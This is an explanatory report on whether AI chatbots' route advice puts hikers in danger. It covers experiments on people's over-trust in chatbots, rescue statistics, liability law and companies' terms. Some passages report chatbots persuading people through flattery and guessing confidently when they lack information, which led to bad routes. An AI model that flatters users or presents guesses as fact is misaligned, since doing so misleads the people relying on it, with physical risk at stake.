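*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether access to a chatbot changes people's readiness to admit ignorance. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a chatbot, which was almost always wrong because people rarely write about such details.

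In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another of the experiments, confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 when the chatbot was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Financial incentives helped a little. In one experiment, people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Chatbot users then declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%, compared with 41% for people without the chatbot. The chatbot users also consulted it less often and got more answers right. Hikers have a much stronger incentive to avoid mistakes because they could fall from a cliff, but they plan at home, where that danger may not feel very real.

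A hiker who can find only a vague description of a route may well pick an easier mountain or phone a ranger. A chatbot can replace that description with a detailed one that contains no more real information, so the hiker is no longer warned that information is lacking. This fits Nick Meyers's suspicion that AI makes inexperienced climbers on Shasta a bit too confident.

People learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

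When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%. The researchers concluded that, without feedback, a chatbot's record made no real difference to how persuasive it was.

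Hikers often don't find out that the advice they followed was bad. Someone who carries too little water on a cool day may get home without noticing, and someone who avoids a dangerous fork by luck never learns that the directions were wrong. After several trips like that, a chatbot can look reliable. When an error does become obvious, as it did on Crown Mountain, the hiker may not be able to do anything about it.

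In another experiment, chatbots persuaded participants 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, so this doesn't show that hikers would believe a chatbot over a ranger. It may be a better indication of how hikers weigh a chatbot against a stranger on the trail. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, so a reply that praises an ambitious plan deserves some suspicion.

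Asking a chatbot to explain its advice may not help people spot errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI adviser was right in 75% of trials and participants saw different amounts of detail about its advice. Under one set of conditions, they rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice and followed 67.8% of the right advice. Under another, they rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice and followed 77.4% of the right advice. The presentation changed how readily people agreed but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

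Participants in the same experiment rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and accepted wrong advice in about 15%. They would have made fewer mistakes by following the AI's advice every time. On a mountain, though, accepting bad advice is much more serious, because the hiker may need a helicopter rescue, whereas rejecting a good route means only a lost day out.

### The case for using a chatbot to prepare

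Beginners often don't know to ask about subjects such as turnaround times or how early it gets dark in a valley. A chatbot can raise these subjects unprompted, and its general safety advice is likely to be sound because so many sources repeat it. It can also find local details that a foreign visitor could easily miss, such as the closures in Gemini's plan for the Tatras.

Direct evidence that this makes hikers safer is lacking. None of these studies compared people who prepared with a chatbot to similar people who prepared without one. There is better evidence that chatbots can give more accurate advice when they draw on good data. In *Lessons from A Large Language Model-based Outdoor Trail Recommendation Chatbot*, Mathew and He (2025) describe Judy, a chatbot that looks up stored information about Connecticut trails before it answers. They report that Judy was easy to use and gave accurate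 recommendations, but they were testing their own system, in a state without high mountains.

*DangerMaps* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about safety advice for travellers in cities. It describes what models learn in training as too coarse for detailed travel advice, but reports that supplying the missing local information made personalized safety advice possible. For hikers, the equivalent would be a chatbot that reads the rangers' latest report and a proper route description. An ordinary chatbot with web search may do this, or it may find an outdated blog post instead.

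Newer models make fewer errors of some kinds. Marcoccia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash the film questions that the weaker chatbot almost always got wrong. All three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. In *TREK*, GPT-5.6 made plans with impossible travel times in 13.3% of tasks, compared with 93.8% for the worst agent. The two Gemini 4 models have far lower guessing rates than any of Google's models had in the spring. However, *LiveGeo* shows that fairly recent models with live tools still miss changes, and some of the newest models guess on more than half of the questions they can't answer.

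The studies also suggest how to get better route advice from a chatbot. Since GPT-5.6 met stated requirements far more reliably than implied ones, hikers should state the date, the start time, the slowest person's longest recent hike, and that nobody is willing to climb using their hands. They can also ask what elevations they should reach by certain times, which could have warned the Shasta party early in the day.

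How much a chatbot helps depends on what the hiker would have done without it. It is a poor replacement for phoning the ranger station or buying a guidebook, but its packing list and reminder about snow are probably an improvement for someone who would otherwise have looked at a few photographs and set off in sneakers, even if the list includes a litre too little water.

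## Whether chatbots have made rescues more common

The rescue counts published so far show no general surge, but they vary too much from year to year to rule out a modest effect from chatbots. Some coverage already treats a rise as fact. In a caption in *AI Chatbots Are Putting Clueless Hikers in Danger*, Landymore describes hikers "ending up in need of rescue" because they follow a chatbot, but the article opens with a single case, the pair in sneakers on Unnecessary Mountain. The subtitle of Peterson's article calls chatbots "the latest new technology to lead to wilderness rescues", though she also reports some of the best figures against a surge.

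### How quickly use has grown

Grand Teton reported that 26% of its visitors use AI for travel information, up from zero a year earlier. The 26% is plausible, but the zero is hard to believe. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) found that a third of American adults already used chatbots in 2024. Miles Partnership (2026), a tourism marketing company, reports that the share of American travellers who plan trips with AI rose from 15.8% to 30.1% in a year. The park may have only recently started asking visitors about AI.

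Surveys closer to hiking give a lower figure. The Dyrt (2026), a campground app, found that 33.6% of US campers would trust AI to recommend a campground but only 10.3% had used it to plan a camping trip.

### What the counts show

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so 2022 is effectively the last year before chatbots.

| Calls or missions | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
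| British Columbia | 2,100 | 1,510 | | | 1,940 |
| North Shore Rescue | 226 | 142 | 158 | 139 | 140 |
| Squamish, B.C. | | | 126 | 121 | |
| Kamloops, B.C. | | | | 79 | 59 |
| Wyoming, all missions | 348 | 381 | 389 | 377 | 466 |
| Wyoming, hiking only | 77 | 72 | 71 | 75 | 92 by November 24 |

British Columbia's search and rescue calls rose by more than a quarter between 2022 and 2025, but the BC Search and Rescue Association had forecast a rise when it announced the 2022 figure. It expected calls to return to pandemic levels by 2026 and to reach 3,000 a year by 2046, and it didn't mention chatbots. If "pandemic levels" means the 2,100 calls of 2021, a straight line from 2022 to 2026 gives about 1,950 calls in 2025, almost exactly the number the association counted.

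Calls to North Shore Rescue, the team that went to Crown Mountain, have not risen. The team's record year was 2021, when COVID-19 restrictions sent inexperienced hikers onto the trails, according to North Shore News' *North Shore Rescue posts second busiest year ever*. The paper's *2022 a major step forward for North Shore Rescue* reported that calls dropped to 142 the next year, and they have stayed near that level. These totals appear to include requests to help other teams. Without those, the team had about 120 calls in 2023, 105 in 2024 and 98 in 2025.

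The North Shore had a bad year for deaths and severe injuries in 2025. Scott Merriman, the leader of North Shore Rescue, couldn't remember a worse one in his 14 years. *Highs and lows for North Shore Rescue in 2025* (Richter, 2026) reports that three of the calls involving deaths or severe injuries happened in unusually icy conditions, and doesn't mention chatbots as a cause.

Other teams' totals have mostly been flat or falling. The Squamish Chief's *A year of ‘complex rescues’ for Squamish SAR* reports a small decline at Squamish. At Whistler, incidents fell 14% in the year to March 2025, ending four years of increases, according to Pique Newsmagazine's *Call-outs to Whistler Search and Rescue down*. A team in Sedona, Arizona, had 80 missions in 2025, compared with an average of 83 over the previous three years, Red Rock News reported. Mount Shasta averages a dozen rescues a year, and Peterson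 wrote in October that 2026 was on course to be an average year.

*Busy Autumn for LBSAR* (Dyer, 2026) reports that the Lions Bay search and rescue team had 42 calls by mid-October 2026, when it would normally have had about 30. Five came within 24 hours in late September. One hiker had fallen, two groups had knee injuries from carrying heavy packs, and one party had got lost using Google Maps. The article gives no cause for the fifth, a night rescue. The team had warned publicly about ChatGPT the year before, so it would probably have mentioned a chatbot if it had known one was involved.

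The other exception is Big Horn County, Wyoming. *Wild Weekend* (Meadows, 2026) reports 47 missions there by late August 2026, compared with 55 in all of 2025. The county's coordinator, Jeff Schmidt, said hikers often underestimate how long it takes to climb Cloud Peak, the highest mountain in the Bighorns. Chatbots can cause that mistake, but hikers also make it without them, and Schmidt didn't mention AI. The count also includes people who turned out not to need help. Of the three calls about hikers during the weekend the article covers, two ended when the hiker was found to be safe.

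### Wyoming's apparent fall

Peterson cites Wyoming as a place where calls have "actually gone down". The state had recorded 312 in 2026 when she wrote, compared with 466 in 2025 and 377 in 2024. But the 2026 figure leaves out the last ten weeks of the year, and the state's teams file some reports late. At the start of January 2025, the database held 329 missions for 2024 (Filpula Ankney, 2025, *Wyoming search and rescue teams bailed out hikers the most in 2024*). Late reports raised that total by 15%, to 377.

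A fair comparison needs the number that the database showed in late October 2025, which does not seem to have been published. The Wyoming Office of Homeland Security's *Wyoming Search and Rescue (SAR) Summary Data* (2025) has the closest figure, 370 missions for that year as of November 24. If missions were spread evenly, about 330 of them would have been in the database by October 22. On that estimate, 2026 was about 6% behind 2025, rather than a third. Even that gap disappears if Peterson's figure was two or three weeks old when she published it.

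Only one team's figures can be compared for the same months in different years. Teton County, which includes Grand Teton, had 45 calls between December 2025 and May 2026, down from more than 60 a year earlier, according to the local news site Buckrail. Nineteen of the 45 came from snowmobilers, so the drop is weak evidence about hikers.

The state's 2025 figures are harder to dismiss. Hiking missions had stayed between 71 and 77 for five years, then reached 92 with five weeks of the year left. Chance would produce a count that high only about 3% of the time, and chatbot use was growing that year. But Teton County's team has had its own helicopter since October 2023, and it now flies many missions for other teams. Buckrail reported a "significant bump" in missions outside the county in 2025, along with nearly 30 helicopter assists in Grand Teton. Some of the increase may therefore reflect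 changes in which teams respond and file reports. If chatbots were the main cause, 2026 should have been busier still. The statewide total doesn't suggest that it was, though the hiking figure for 2026 will be a better test.

### How large an effect would have to be

Annual rescue totals vary enough that they could hide even a large effect from chatbots. If chatbots doubled the risk for everyone who planned with them, total rescues would rise by only about 12% as use grew from 15.8% to 30.1% of hikers. North Shore Rescue's calls rose 11% in 2023 and fell 12% in 2024, and no one has linked either change to AI.

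The share of rescued hikers who had used AI is more informative. Mount Shasta has a dozen rescues a year. If 26% of climbers there use AI, and using it has no effect on their risk, about three of those rescues will still involve AI users. Newspapers could accurately report all three as cases of hikers stranded after using AI, even though AI caused none of them.

If AI does change the risk, the share changes too. Call the share of all hikers who use AI *p*, and call their risk relative to other hikers *r*. AI users will then make up *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*) of the rescues. With *p* at 26%, the formula gives these results:

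| Effect of AI on a user's risk | AI users among 12 rescues | AI users among 100 rescues | Change in total rescues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves it | 1.8 | 15 | 13% fewer |
| None | 3.1 | 26 | None |
| Raises it by a fifth | 3.6 | 30 | 5% more |
| Doubles it | 5.0 | 41 | 26% more |
| Triples it | 6.2 | 51 | 52% more |

Nick Meyers knew of only one AI-linked rescue on Shasta when Jefferson Public Radio interviewed him in September 2026. Three would be expected if AI had no effect, but the lower count isn't evidence that AI protects climbers. Chance would produce one or no such rescues in about one year in seven, and other climbers may have used AI without saying so. Five or more rescues would be weak evidence of harm, since chance would produce that many in nearly one year in five.

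The example assumes that climbers on Shasta use AI as much as visitors to Grand Teton do. At The Dyrt's figure of 10.3%, the expected number of AI users among the twelve falls from three to about one. The example also assumes that AI users resemble other hikers in every other way, which is doubtful. Great Walks' *AI growing more popular for trip planning* (2025) reports that 40% of travellers under 35 in one survey had planned with AI, compared with 20% of those 55 and older. If most rescued climbers are young, four or five in twelve could be AI users even if AI did no harm.

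Age matters because young men are also more likely to die in the mountains. The coroners' first analysis of hiking and climbing deaths in British Columbia, described in the Outdoor Recreation Council of BC's *Building a safer backcountry*, found 143 between 2016 and 2025. More than 70% of the dead were men, mostly in their twenties. Seventeen people died in 2025, slightly above the yearly average of 14.

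To detect an effect, rescuers would have to ask everyone they help what they used to plan their route, and someone would have to ask hikers at the same trailheads the same question. The study should compare people of similar age and experience. A hundred rescued hikers would be enough to detect a doubling of risk, since 41 AI users among them would occur by chance only about once in a thousand samples. Detecting a 20% increase would take more than a thousand rescued hikers.

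British Columbia has enough rescues to study whether chatbots have made them more common. Hiking made up about 41% of incidents in 2022, according to *More than 1,700 people saved by B.C. search and rescue in 2022*, and the same share of the 2025 total would be about 800. However, 95% of the people who need rescue in the province are local, according to the Outdoor Recreation Council, so a survey of tourists would be a poor guide to how many people who need rescue use AI.

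### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Rescuers don't appear to ask routinely about AI. Wyoming's published records sort missions by activity, such as hiking, hunting or snowmobiling, and the Sedona team sorts its missions by type, including 26 searches for lost hikers in 2025. Neither set of records shows where people got their information. AI use becomes known mainly when hikers mention it themselves, as the men on Shasta did to a deputy, so the known cases must leave out some rescues in which a chatbot's advice did harm.

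Reporters choose among the cases they hear about, and a chatbot makes a rescue much more newsworthy. Safe trips don't make the news. Grand Teton had an estimated 827,777 visitors in July 2021, its busiest month up to then, according to the Pinedale Roundup. If 26% of visitors in such a month used AI for travel information, that would be about 215,000 people, and nearly all of them would go home without incident.

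Even when a hiker mentions a chatbot, it may not have been the main source. The Department of Conservation's *Visitor Risk Perception and Messaging Influence Research* found that visitors to New Zealand's tracks used an average of three sources to plan. Both the 16-year-old on Crown Mountain and the men on Shasta had used at least three sources. A count of "AllTrails-linked rescues" made in the same way as a count of chatbot-linked rescues would include both cases.

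The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor whose AI-written entries rely on news stories and so reflect the press's choices. Its entry on Shasta applies a broad test, under which an event qualifies if the use of an AI system "directly or indirectly led to harm". The OECD's *AI Route Guidance Leads Tourists into Danger in Polish Tatra Mountains* (2026) bases the incident label on a news story, noting that "the article explicitly states" that the tourists followed AI advice.

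Some claims in the OECD monitor go beyond the evidence. *Hikers Stranded on Unnecessary Mountain After Relying on ChatGPT* (OECD, 2025) calls ChatGPT's output "inaccurate or insufficiently detailed", though nobody has published what ChatGPT told the pair. Its summary also omits Google Maps, which the OECD entry on Mount Fromme counts as AI. The monitor is useful for finding cases, but the number of entries could rise because the press is more interested or because more ordinary software contains AI, even if accidents don't increase.

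### Instagram, phones and Google Maps

Peterson notes that rescuers had similar worries about Instagram about a decade ago, and about Google Maps and smartphones before that. Later figures only partly support these worries.

Some rescue calls are probably made only because people have a phone signal, but phones have also made searches much shorter. In North Shore News' *North Shore Rescue reaches new heights in 2024*, Merriman says all-night searches with several ground teams were common a decade earlier. North Shore Rescue now usually knows where the person is before it sets out. In September 2025 it used a device on a helicopter that works like a portable cell tower to find an injured cyclist who had been missing overnight in the woods.

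Instagram's effect is harder to separate from the growth in hiking. Wyoming averaged 39 hiking missions a year from 2012 to 2015 and 46 from 2016 to 2019, a modest rise during the years when people were worrying about social media. The average for 2020 to 2024 was 74. Most of that increase came in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and hiking missions have not gone back down since. The Pinedale Roundup reported that summer use of one Grand Teton trailhead rose by 91% between 2016 and 2020. Hiking missions across the state rose by 60% over the same period. One trailhead can't represent Wyoming, but the figures are consistent with more people hiking and no increase in the risk to each hiker.

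People still worry about social media even where rescue calls have fallen. CFJC Today's *KSAR reports increase to water rescues, concern over social media influenced calls* (2026) reported this concern after a year in which the Kamloops team's callouts dropped by a quarter.

There is better evidence that bad route descriptions cause rescues. Staff at Olympic National Park, in Washington state, corrected the AllTrails descriptions of its most popular trails and began sending weather and road closure alerts through the app. According to the Outdoor Recreation Council, these changes cut search and rescue incidents by 66% on the busiest trails. The council doesn't give the number of incidents or describe a comparison group, and a fall that large could be partly due to chance or an unusually bad year beforehand. But if even half of it is real, the quality of what hikers read makes a considerable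 difference. In that case, chatbots could cause rescues by spreading poor descriptions or prevent them by providing good ones.

Poor preparation was common long before hikers used chatbots. The Mountain Safety Council's *Measuring the Impact of Plan My Walk* (2024) counted 3,669 hikers who needed search and rescue help in New Zealand between 2010 and 2017. More than half of the incidents came from inadequate preparation, including missing gear, overambitious trips and poor fitness. Some hikers who now set out badly prepared after asking a chatbot would have been badly prepared without one.

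### Why some people expect more rescues

Chip Jenkins, Grand Teton's superintendent, expects AI use there to keep growing. The park already tells visitors to treat AI as a starting point and check the details, because AI can send them to the wrong trail, Buckrail reported in July 2026. Sandra Riches, who runs British Columbia's outdoor safety program AdventureSmart, warned in InsideHook's *Experts Raise Concerns Over AI-Generated Hiking Routes* that hikers who trust such routes blindly risk getting lost. She was responding to AllTrails' addition of AI-powered custom routes to a paid membership. As trail apps add such features, hikers who use AI will become harder to distinguish from those who don't.

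It is reasonable to expect more rescues, because chatbots make mistakes about routes, people tend to follow their advice, and more hikers use them each year. Chatbots could also raise the total without making anyone's trip riskier, by encouraging people to hike who would otherwise have stayed home. Jim Moss, a Colorado lawyer and search and rescue volunteer, told Peterson that two decades of media encouragement had already put more people outdoors, and that it was unclear how bad advice from AI would affect them. Meyers also said it remained to be seen whether rescues would increase.

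Rescues of people who planned with AI will almost certainly become more common. If 60% of climbers on Shasta start using AI to plan and this doesn't affect their safety, about seven of the mountain's dozen annual rescues will involve someone who used it.

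## What AI companies, rescuers and hikers are responsible for

People who discuss these rescues tend to hold one of three views. Some think the hiker is responsible for deciding to set out and keep going. Others think a company should be held responsible when it gives confident advice about something dangerous. A third group divides the responsibility between them and expects more care from the company when the user is a minor or a beginner.

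### The hiker's decision

The Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office placed much of the blame on the Shasta party's planning, ABC News reported, and the 16-year-old on Crown Mountain said the mistake was his own.

The best argument for holding hikers responsible is that only they are on the mountain. They can see the rock, notice that they are tired, check the time and turn round, and they usually have hours to do so. Nobody at Google could have stopped the men on Shasta, who climbed for 16 hours before they reached the summit.

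There is also an argument about incentives. If companies paid for every bad route, hikers would have less reason to check one.

Beginners can't check for a danger they have never heard of. The men on Shasta could tell that they were slow, but someone new to big mountains may not realize how dangerous it is to reach a summit at 7 p.m. Companies can also expect people to rely too much on chatbots, since people in experiments accepted a chatbot's wrong answers even when they could say they didn't know. Even when a hiker admits a mistake, the company can also be at fault.

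### The company's advice

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI decide whether their chatbots answer requests for routes, whether they ask questions first, and how certain the answers sound. They also know much more than their users about how often the answers are wrong. A company can change its chatbot for everyone at once, whereas rescuers have to persuade hikers a few at a time.

The case against a company is stronger if it had a chance to learn of a specific error. In July 2026, Google Maps gave the Howe Sound Crest hikers far too short a walking time. When Cyca tried a similar itinerary for an article published on September 1, Google Maps still showed less than six hours. It isn't clear whether anyone had reported the error to Google, but the company hardly needs a report to know that walking times on steep, rough ground are too short.

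The companies can reasonably reply that they can't survey every mountain, and that many of their users would otherwise plan from a few photographs rather than ask a ranger. If the threat of lawsuits made chatbots refuse all questions about hiking, beginners would lose sound advice about headlamps and daylight along with the bad advice about routes. The evidence that a chatbot caused any of the known strandings is also fairly weak.

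### Minors and beginners

An experienced climber who asks for a description of Clear Creek needs little protection, but three novices need more. A human guide who learned that they were novices would change the advice, and a chatbot can often find this out by asking. On the middle view, the company is responsible for making its chatbot use what the user has said and ask a few obvious questions, while the hiker is responsible for answering honestly and for what happens on the hike.

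One objection is that a chatbot can't verify the answers. Teenagers lie about their age, and checking everyone's documents would be very intrusive for the sake of a few hiking plans. Age is also a poor guide to ability. The 16-year-old had survival training and a well-stocked pack, and was better prepared than many adult hikers. Asking users about the hardest route they have completed would be more useful than asking their age.

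The middle view still fits the cases best. Under this view, Google is partly responsible for the shortage of supplies on Shasta and probably for the time estimate, while the hikers are mostly responsible for being near the summit at sunset. Nobody can fairly assign Anthropic a share of the responsibility for the Crown Mountain case until someone publishes the conversation.

### What the companies tell users

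All three companies warn that their chatbots make mistakes. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) give the most pointed warning, that answers can contain errors "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail or specificity". A fluent route description can mislead hikers in this way. The warning also shows that Anthropic foresees the problem, which could count against the company when blame is assigned.

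| | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) | OpenAI (ChatGPT, outside Europe) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Confirm answers independently before relying on them | Gemini can hallucinate and present false information as fact | Don't treat answers as the only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice |
| Physical risk | No specific warning with the accuracy and liability clauses; use is at the user's own risk | No specific warning on the help page about responses | No specific warning; use is at the user's sole risk |
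| Minimum age | 18, or higher where local law requires | The age for managing a Google Account | 13, or higher where local law requires; under 18 with a parent's permission |

Google's warnings come from its *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, which also tells people not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. The age rule comes from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. In May 2026, it recorded that Google had replaced a minimum age of 13 with the account rule. OpenAI's column comes from its *Terms of Use* (2026).

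The 16-year-old was too young to use Claude under Anthropic's terms, which were already in force at the time. ConductAtlas found the same version still in place on October 21, about two weeks after his rescue. No report explains how he had access. Anthropic could argue that it had told people his age not to use Claude, but an age limit doesn't keep teenagers out unless the company enforces it. Parents who have never read the terms may also assume that their children are allowed to use a homework tool.

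The terms also limit what a company would pay. Both companies cap their liability at $100 or the user's recent fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic counts the last six months of fees and OpenAI the last twelve, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI. Both acknowledge that some places don't allow such limits. OpenAI also requires most disputes to go to a private arbitrator unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening an account.

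OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, are better for users. The company promises to provide its service with "reasonable skill and care" and accepts responsibility for loss that was reasonably foreseeable when the user agreed to the terms. Consumers can sue in their local courts, and the $100 cap applies only to business use. OpenAI can evidently offer a chatbot without shifting nearly all the risk to users, at least under pressure from consumer law.

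In its terms for Google Maps, Google (2025) tells users that actual conditions may differ from the map, that they should exercise "independent judgment", and that they use the service at their own risk. The terms don't mention hiking. Google has apparently been more direct elsewhere, since Cyca's headline advises hikers to avoid Google Maps and adds that "even Google says so". Few people who use Google Maps for walking directions will have seen either statement.

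### What a chatbot could do differently

Companies could change how a chatbot handles a hiking request in several ways.

| Change | What it could prevent | What it would cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a warning | Some misplaced trust, if the warning names the actual hazard | Almost nothing to add, but people stop reading a warning that appears every time |
| Ask about experience | Routes and schedules that are too ambitious for a beginner | One extra message; some users will overstate their ability |
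| Link to current conditions | Surprises from snow, closures and storms | A web search for each plan; many mountains have no good page to link to |
| Refuse to describe a line through technical terrain | Walkers following directions onto a climb | Climbers lose a legitimate use, and walkers may turn to a worse source |

A general warning that AI makes mistakes would probably help hikers the least, because chatbots already carry one. A specific warning, such as "Snow is likely above 1,000 metres in April, so wear boots", would have been far more useful to the pair in sneakers on Unnecessary Mountain.

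AI companies could probably help hikers most, for the effort involved, by having chatbots ask about their experience. If Gemini had asked the men on Shasta about their longest climb and used the answer, it might have told them to allow more time and carry more water. The question might also have kept the novice from Suzhou off Tonggongjian.

A chatbot can easily link to current conditions where rangers publish reports, as they do on Shasta. The link also sends hikers to people who have seen the mountain recently, but it would not help with a wrong turn.

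Refusing to give directions would protect hikers only when the chatbot identifies the terrain as technical. The tool in the Tatras would have had no reason to refuse unless it had identified the Świnicka Ławka as a climbers' ledge, and in that case it could have told the tourists so and offered them the normal trail. A strict rule could also block good advice. Even the easiest way up Shasta involves some scrambling, so a chatbot might refuse to describe it. A better rule might be to state the route's grade, explain the likely consequences of a fall, and give directions only after the user has described some experience on similar ground. Neither rule would have stopped the 16-year-old from mistaking a ridge for a gully.

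### Mushrooms and walking directions

An injured hiker who sued an AI company in the United States would probably claim both negligence and strict product liability. To prove negligence, the hiker must show that the company owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused the injury. Under strict product liability, the seller of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes even if the seller was careful. This second claim therefore depends on whether a chatbot, or its answer, is a "product".

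The closest legal precedent on bad guidebooks is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). In 1988, two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, Putnam. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Putnam. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that a publisher has no duty to check a book's accuracy or to warn readers that it hasn't done so.

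The court rejected the mushroom hunters' comparison of the encyclopedia to aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. It considered a chart a technical tool, like a compass, and the encyclopedia more like a book about how to use such a tool. In a footnote, the court wrote that a maker can be liable if "the compass malfunctions and leads you over a cliff". It added that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also count as a product.

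This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. Its answer is prose, like the encyclopedia, but software produces it at one person's request, often for practical use. Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, whereas an AI company's own model writes the answer. A company can also take on a duty by vouching for something. The court cited a case in which the magazine *Good Housekeeping* was liable for a defective product that carried its seal. A lawyer might try to use Google's Gemini survival series in the same way. That argument would be weak, because a television series is not a guarantee and Google announced it only after the Shasta rescue.

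No later court appears to have overruled *Winter*. But the Ninth Circuit was applying California law, and California's courts can read that law differently.

Lauren Rosenberg was following Google Maps walking directions along a rural Utah highway with no sidewalks when a car hit her as she crossed it. A Utah trial court dismissed her claim against Google on May 27, 2011, according to Balasubramani's *Injured Pedestrian Can’t Sue Google for Providing Faulty Map Information*.

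The judge weighed four factors, according to the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Utah Trial Court Rejects “Negligent Directions” Claim Against Google*. The harm was foreseeable, which favoured Rosenberg. But she had no special relationship with Google, an accident was unlikely if she looked for cars, and public policy weighed heavily against her. The judge thought that checking every route would be an onerous burden on a useful service, and worried that making Google responsible would reduce pedestrians' responsibility for their own safety.

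Rosenberg argued that Google shouldn't get a publisher's protection because it was advising her personally. The judge disagreed because anyone who entered the same start and finish would get the same directions. This reasoning is weaker for a chatbot, which may give two people different answers to the same question and may tailor its reply to what a user has said about their fitness. Balasubramani thought that even in 2011 a paid navigation service might have fared worse than Google because it deals with customers one to one. *Rosenberg v. Harwood* is a trial court decision, so it doesn't bind judges elsewhere.

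In a later suit, the family of a driver named Paxson, who died at a collapsed bridge in North Carolina, alleges that Google failed to redirect or warn him. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023) notes that the family also sued those it considered responsible for the bridge, which had no barricades. After a mountain accident, there is often no comparable party to sue, because no one is required to fence off cliffs.

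### Whether a chatbot is a product

The most important recent ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, by a federal trial court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after her teenage son died. The company argued that its app was a service, but in May 2025 the judge let the product claims go ahead because the alleged harm came from defects in the app's design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*. Google remained a defendant as the alleged maker of a component.

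The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not find that the app was defective. In July 2025, the court refused to allow an early appeal on the question, according to the National Law Review, and the parties reportedly agreed to settle in January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* says the decision signals a shift, since courts had long hesitated to treat software as a product. But *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will extend strict liability to language models.

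In October 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Two suits over medical advice look more like a hiker's case than *Garcia* does, because the users were allegedly harmed by following ChatGPT's instructions. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports parents' claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off her anti-seizure medication. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a man's claim that inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. If either suit succeeds, it will help an injured hiker more than *Garcia* does.

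After *Garcia*, a hiker's lawyer would probably challenge the chatbot's design instead of a wrong sentence about a gully. The lawyer might argue that the company built a chatbot that guesses when it lacks information, or that gives mountain routes without asking about the hiker's experience.

### Whether a stranded hiker has sued

Coverage of the rescues mentions no lawsuit by a stranded hiker against an AI company, though a claim in private arbitration might never be reported. Most of these hikers would have little to claim. The worst reported injury on Shasta was a hurt knee, and the 16-year-old came down unharmed in a province that doesn't charge for rescues.

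A badly injured hiker would have more reason to sue but would still have to prove that the advice caused the accident. If a jury valued a broken leg at $50,000 and found the hiker 70% at fault, the hiker would get $15,000 in California, which reduces damages by the injured person's share of fault. In North Carolina, any fault by the injured person can defeat a negligence claim completely. If the court upheld the company's terms, a hiker with a free account would get no more than $100.

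The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will cover software, including AI systems, marketed from December 9, 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless, and the company can't use its terms to avoid liability. But the directive's preamble excludes information itself, such as the content of e-books, so a European hiker might have the same argument as an American one over whether the fault lay in the software or only in the information it gave. The two Lithuanians in the Tatras couldn't use the new rules, because they were rescued in July, before the rules apply, and the reports don't mention an injury.

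### What rescuers owe, and what they advise

Rescue teams have accepted a duty to help people regardless of who was at fault. They also shape how the public understands an accident, because reporters usually call them first. A team that blames "AI" without saying whether the hiker used a chatbot or Google Maps makes it harder to learn from the case. Asking the hiker for a screenshot of the advice would take a minute and settle many disputes about these rescues.

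Rescuers' advice on planning is mostly older than chatbots. Maria Masiar of the Lions Bay team told Cyca that people who get imagery, weather alerts or fire hazards online have to be "really prudent". On Shasta, hikers can check a chatbot's plan by phoning the ranger station and reading the climbing rangers' latest report. For steep ground, other climbers are a better source than general hiking apps. If a chatbot and a ranger disagree about a route, the hiker should follow the ranger's advice.

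The B.C. program AdventureSmart tells hikers to carry certain essentials on every trip:

- a headlamp or flashlight with spare batteries
- extra food, water and clothing
- a map or other navigation aid, and a way to call for help
- a whistle or other signalling device
- a first aid kit, a pocket knife and a way to light a fire
- sun protection and an emergency shelter

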